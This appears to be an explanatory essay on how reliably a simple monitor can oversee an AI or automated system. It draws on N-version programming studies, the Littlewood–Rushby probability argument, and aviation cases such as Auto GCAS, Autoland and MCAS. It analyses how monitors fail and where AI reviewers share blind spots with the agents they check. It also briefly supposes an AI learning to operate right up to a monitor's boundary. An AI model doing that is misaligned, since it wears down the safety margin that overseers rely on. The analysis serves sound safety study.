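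Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all the same ones. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed together. The Californian program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginian one, even though they were written on opposite sides of the country. The two may still have given different wrong answers. If so, a computer comparing them could have detected that something was wrong.

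Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.00015, and the programs compared numbers with limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line in more than one order. The specification was clear in both cases, so a better one would not have prevented the mistakes.

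The same data also show that a second system can help a great deal, even when its developers have greatly exaggerated how much. The average program failed 702 times in a million tests. The published counts imply that two programs picked at random failed together only about 13 times, so adding a second program removed most of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

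Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce the shared faults.

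Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that failures are independent at the level of reliability aircraft need. Some aircraft functions are allowed at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this through flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

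Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Cost used to be the main obstacle, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. But if one language model writes all five, they could all contain the same misreading of the specification, so the developer would still have to measure how often the versions fail together.

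### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of evidence about the second system. Littlewood had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that such a claim might be credible.

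They call a system "perfect" if it will never violate its critical safety requirements, however long it runs. Engineers can't be certain that a system is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it isn't. For the drone, take the AI as the main system and the boundary monitor as the possibly perfect one. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The AI and the monitor can fail together only if the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor never fails.
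2. Assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, namely that it fails every time the AI does.
3. A hard flight makes the AI more likely to fail, but it can't put a flaw into the monitor. The flaw was either there before take-off or it wasn't.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ P(AI fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

If the AI fails once in 1,000 times and the monitor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, they fail together at most once in 100,000 times. Multiplying the two numbers is valid because the chance of imperfection describes the monitor as a whole, not its performance on a particular flight.

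The argument must allow for anything the two systems share, such as a sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for these common causes and suggest that one in 100,000 is a cautious figure. Their worked example then gives about two failures in 100,000, twice the simple product. This allowance soon limits what a company can claim. If engineers made the AI ten times as reliable and the monitor 100 times less likely to be imperfect, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

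An assessor also can only estimate the two probabilities, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. If the AI fails a test because its developers misunderstood what counts as the edge of the corridor, the assessor may wonder whether the monitor's developers misunderstood it too. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this difficulty. An earlier remedy is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% sure of one figure and 90% sure of the other can be at least 85% sure of the product.

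When Littlewood and Rushby wrote, nobody had experience estimating the probability of imperfection. They considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple software that had been formally verified, or mathematically proved to meet its specification. A single failure in final testing would invalidate the claim, and the engineers would have to replace the monitor.

This is good support for the boundary monitor, which compares a position with a line on a map, but not for a learned detector of people. Engineers already know that such a detector makes mistakes, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. With that value, the formula shows only that both systems fail together no more often than the AI fails, which was already obvious. The detector may still be useful, but its developer has to measure how often its errors coincide with the AI's.

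### When the monitor intervenes wrongly

A monitor can also cause an accident by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby count these wrongful interventions separately:

wrongful interventions per hour ≤ shared causes + (rate if imperfect × P(monitor is imperfect)).

Suppose a flawed monitor would wrongly land the drone once in 1,000 hours, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor is flawed. Apart from shared causes, the expected rate is one wrongful landing in a million hours. The designer then multiplies the rate of missed dangers by the harm each one does, does the same for wrongful interventions, and adds the two. A monitor that causes rare but very harmful interventions can be worse than having no monitor.

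In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover after the aircraft had stalled several times in succession. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset of the data system, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

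The monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified, but a monitor is only as reliable as the sign it checks for. The designers had treated implausible data as a sign of a broken data system, and in an extreme manoeuvre the data looked implausible even though the system was working.

Attempts to avoid false alarms can also make a monitor less independent. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because the tanks supplying them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Both fuel management computers had faults, and the one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. Another component measured the fuel independently and could warn of a low level, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to prevent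 false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the independent warning always reach the crew.

### Auto GCAS

The best-known success of an automatic monitor is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter aircraft. It stops pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which happens when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

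The system runs in the background and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, says it relies on GPS for the aircraft's position.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up in time to help finish it.

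These saves are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died. But there are too few of them to establish how often it works. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from crashes into the ground. Twelve successes and no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 78%. Showing a rate of at least 98% would take 149 successes without a failure, so that figure has to rest on analysis and test flights.

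The F-16 is also a favourable case because the pilot and the monitor fail for different reasons. The forces that make a pilot faint don't affect a computer. A machine overseeing another machine lacks this advantage if both depend on the same camera, GPS signal or training data.

Even a pilot and a computer can share a weakness. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the loss of an F-16 near Osan, South Korea, on 6 May 2023. About 11 seconds after take-off, in thick cloud, the aircraft lost part of its electrical power. The main horizon display began to give a false picture, with no fault warning. The standby display disagreed with it, and the pilot became disoriented and descended unintentionally.

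Auto GCAS was built for this kind of situation, but the aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS failure when the power failed. The same fault had misled the pilot and disabled the system meant to protect him. He ejected about 700 feet above the ground with minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed. The investigators couldn't determine why the power had failed. A separate power supply for Auto GCAS might not have been enough, because the disruption also corrupted the navigation data the system depends on.

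### Why nuisance activations matter so much

An unnecessary pull-up can ruin a training exercise or endanger a nearby aircraft. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighters, requires Auto GCAS to act only when it has to. The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above the recovery itself.

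That order makes sense for a safety system that a pilot can switch off. If Auto GCAS prevented 98% of collisions when switched on, but annoyed pilots so much that they flew a third of their missions without it, it would prevent only about 65% overall. Lockheed Martin and AFRL publish the number of saves but not the number of unnecessary activations, so outsiders can't tell how well the designers avoided them.

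Pilots seem generally satisfied with Auto-GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. They also reported that a display showing when the system was about to act might change how they flew. Similarly, an AI trained alongside a boundary monitor that always caught it in time might learn to operate right up to the boundary.

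The ranking doesn't apply directly to a drone with nobody on board. Most F-16 pilots avoid the ground without help, so Auto GCAS can wait until a collision is almost certain. An operational oversight system at Level 3B has no attentive human to avoid hazards first, so it would have to act earlier and would raise more false alarms.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland goes further than Auto GCAS, because it can fly an aircraft to an airport and land it after the pilot is incapacitated. Its first emergency use outside testing was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers developed a cabin pressure problem after taking off from Aspen, Colorado.

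The operator's chief executive said Autoland switched itself on when the air in the cabin became too thin (FLYING, *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*). According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control. The Federal Aviation Administration told ABC News that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, 2025). Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt. Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation*).

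The flight shows that a machine can carry out a whole fallback in real traffic, from the decision to divert to the landing, which is much more than a pull-up. But one success is very weak statistical evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt.

The two pilots were also awake throughout. Thin air is a sign that a crew may soon pass out, but it doesn't show whether the pilots have put their masks on. The system therefore detected the thin air correctly, but the crew may not have needed it to activate. The activation did no harm because the pilots could judge the situation for themselves and let the landing continue. They were overseeing the machine, so this was closer to direct monitoring than to delegated oversight.

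### MCAS and the single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft carried two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

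MCAS was part of the flight controls and didn't oversee another system, but it could move the aircraft on its own, as an operational oversight system would need to do. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, this kind of accident belongs under shared causes. Proving the software correct would not have helped, because correct software still pushes the nose down when it receives a false reading. Littlewood and Rushby had already pointed out this weakness in discussing a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor method of filtering out false readings of the same angle had no separate backup.

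Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree too much. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the safe response is to leave the flying to the pilots. A Level 3B drone has no pilot to take over, so if its overseer switches itself off after a disagreement, the drone flies on without oversight. It would need a third sensor to break the tie or a fallback that works without the disputed measurement.

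### From one hazard to general watchfulness

Auto GCAS detects impending collisions with the ground, and Autoland responded to low cabin pressure on that flight. An attentive human watches for both and for many other problems. Designers could try to match that breadth by adding more simple monitors, and the argument from possible perfection would at least still apply to each one.

The history of Auto GCAS suggests that this would be slow. It drew on nearly three decades of research, and it does nothing about mid-air collisions, which cause about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL successfully flight-tested a system for both ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but years later still had no suitable data link to bring it into service. A second hazard can require a new source of information. A map is enough to avoid a mountain, because the mountain doesn't move, but to avoid another fighter, each aircraft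 has to know where the other is at every moment, and sharing that information takes a fast, encrypted connection.

Using more monitors would also cause more false interruptions. If each of twenty monitors wrongly interrupted one flight in 1,000, together they would interrupt about one in fifty. Two monitors could also issue opposite commands, for example when the ground is close below and another aircraft is close above. Another program would have to choose between them, and a mistake in that program could make all twenty ineffective. Littlewood and Rushby's result for two systems depends on the systems sharing very little machinery of this kind.

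The alternative is a single learned overseer that looks for anything unusual. Some developers of software agents already let a second AI model approve an agent's actions in the user's place. Such a reviewer can consider actions that nobody wrote a rule for. But it is far too complex to count as possibly perfect, and it may share the agent's blind spots if both learned from similar text. Its miss rate is informative only if the developer measures it on the mistakes this particular agent makes.

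All these aviation cases also had a pilot on board. The F-16 pilots dealt with engine trouble, weather and other traffic, while Auto GCAS intervened only for the one hazard it could recognise. Its 12 saves are therefore good reason to trust a machine with a declared hazard that it can measure in time and can escape, but they are almost no evidence of what happens when the machine must also detect everything else.
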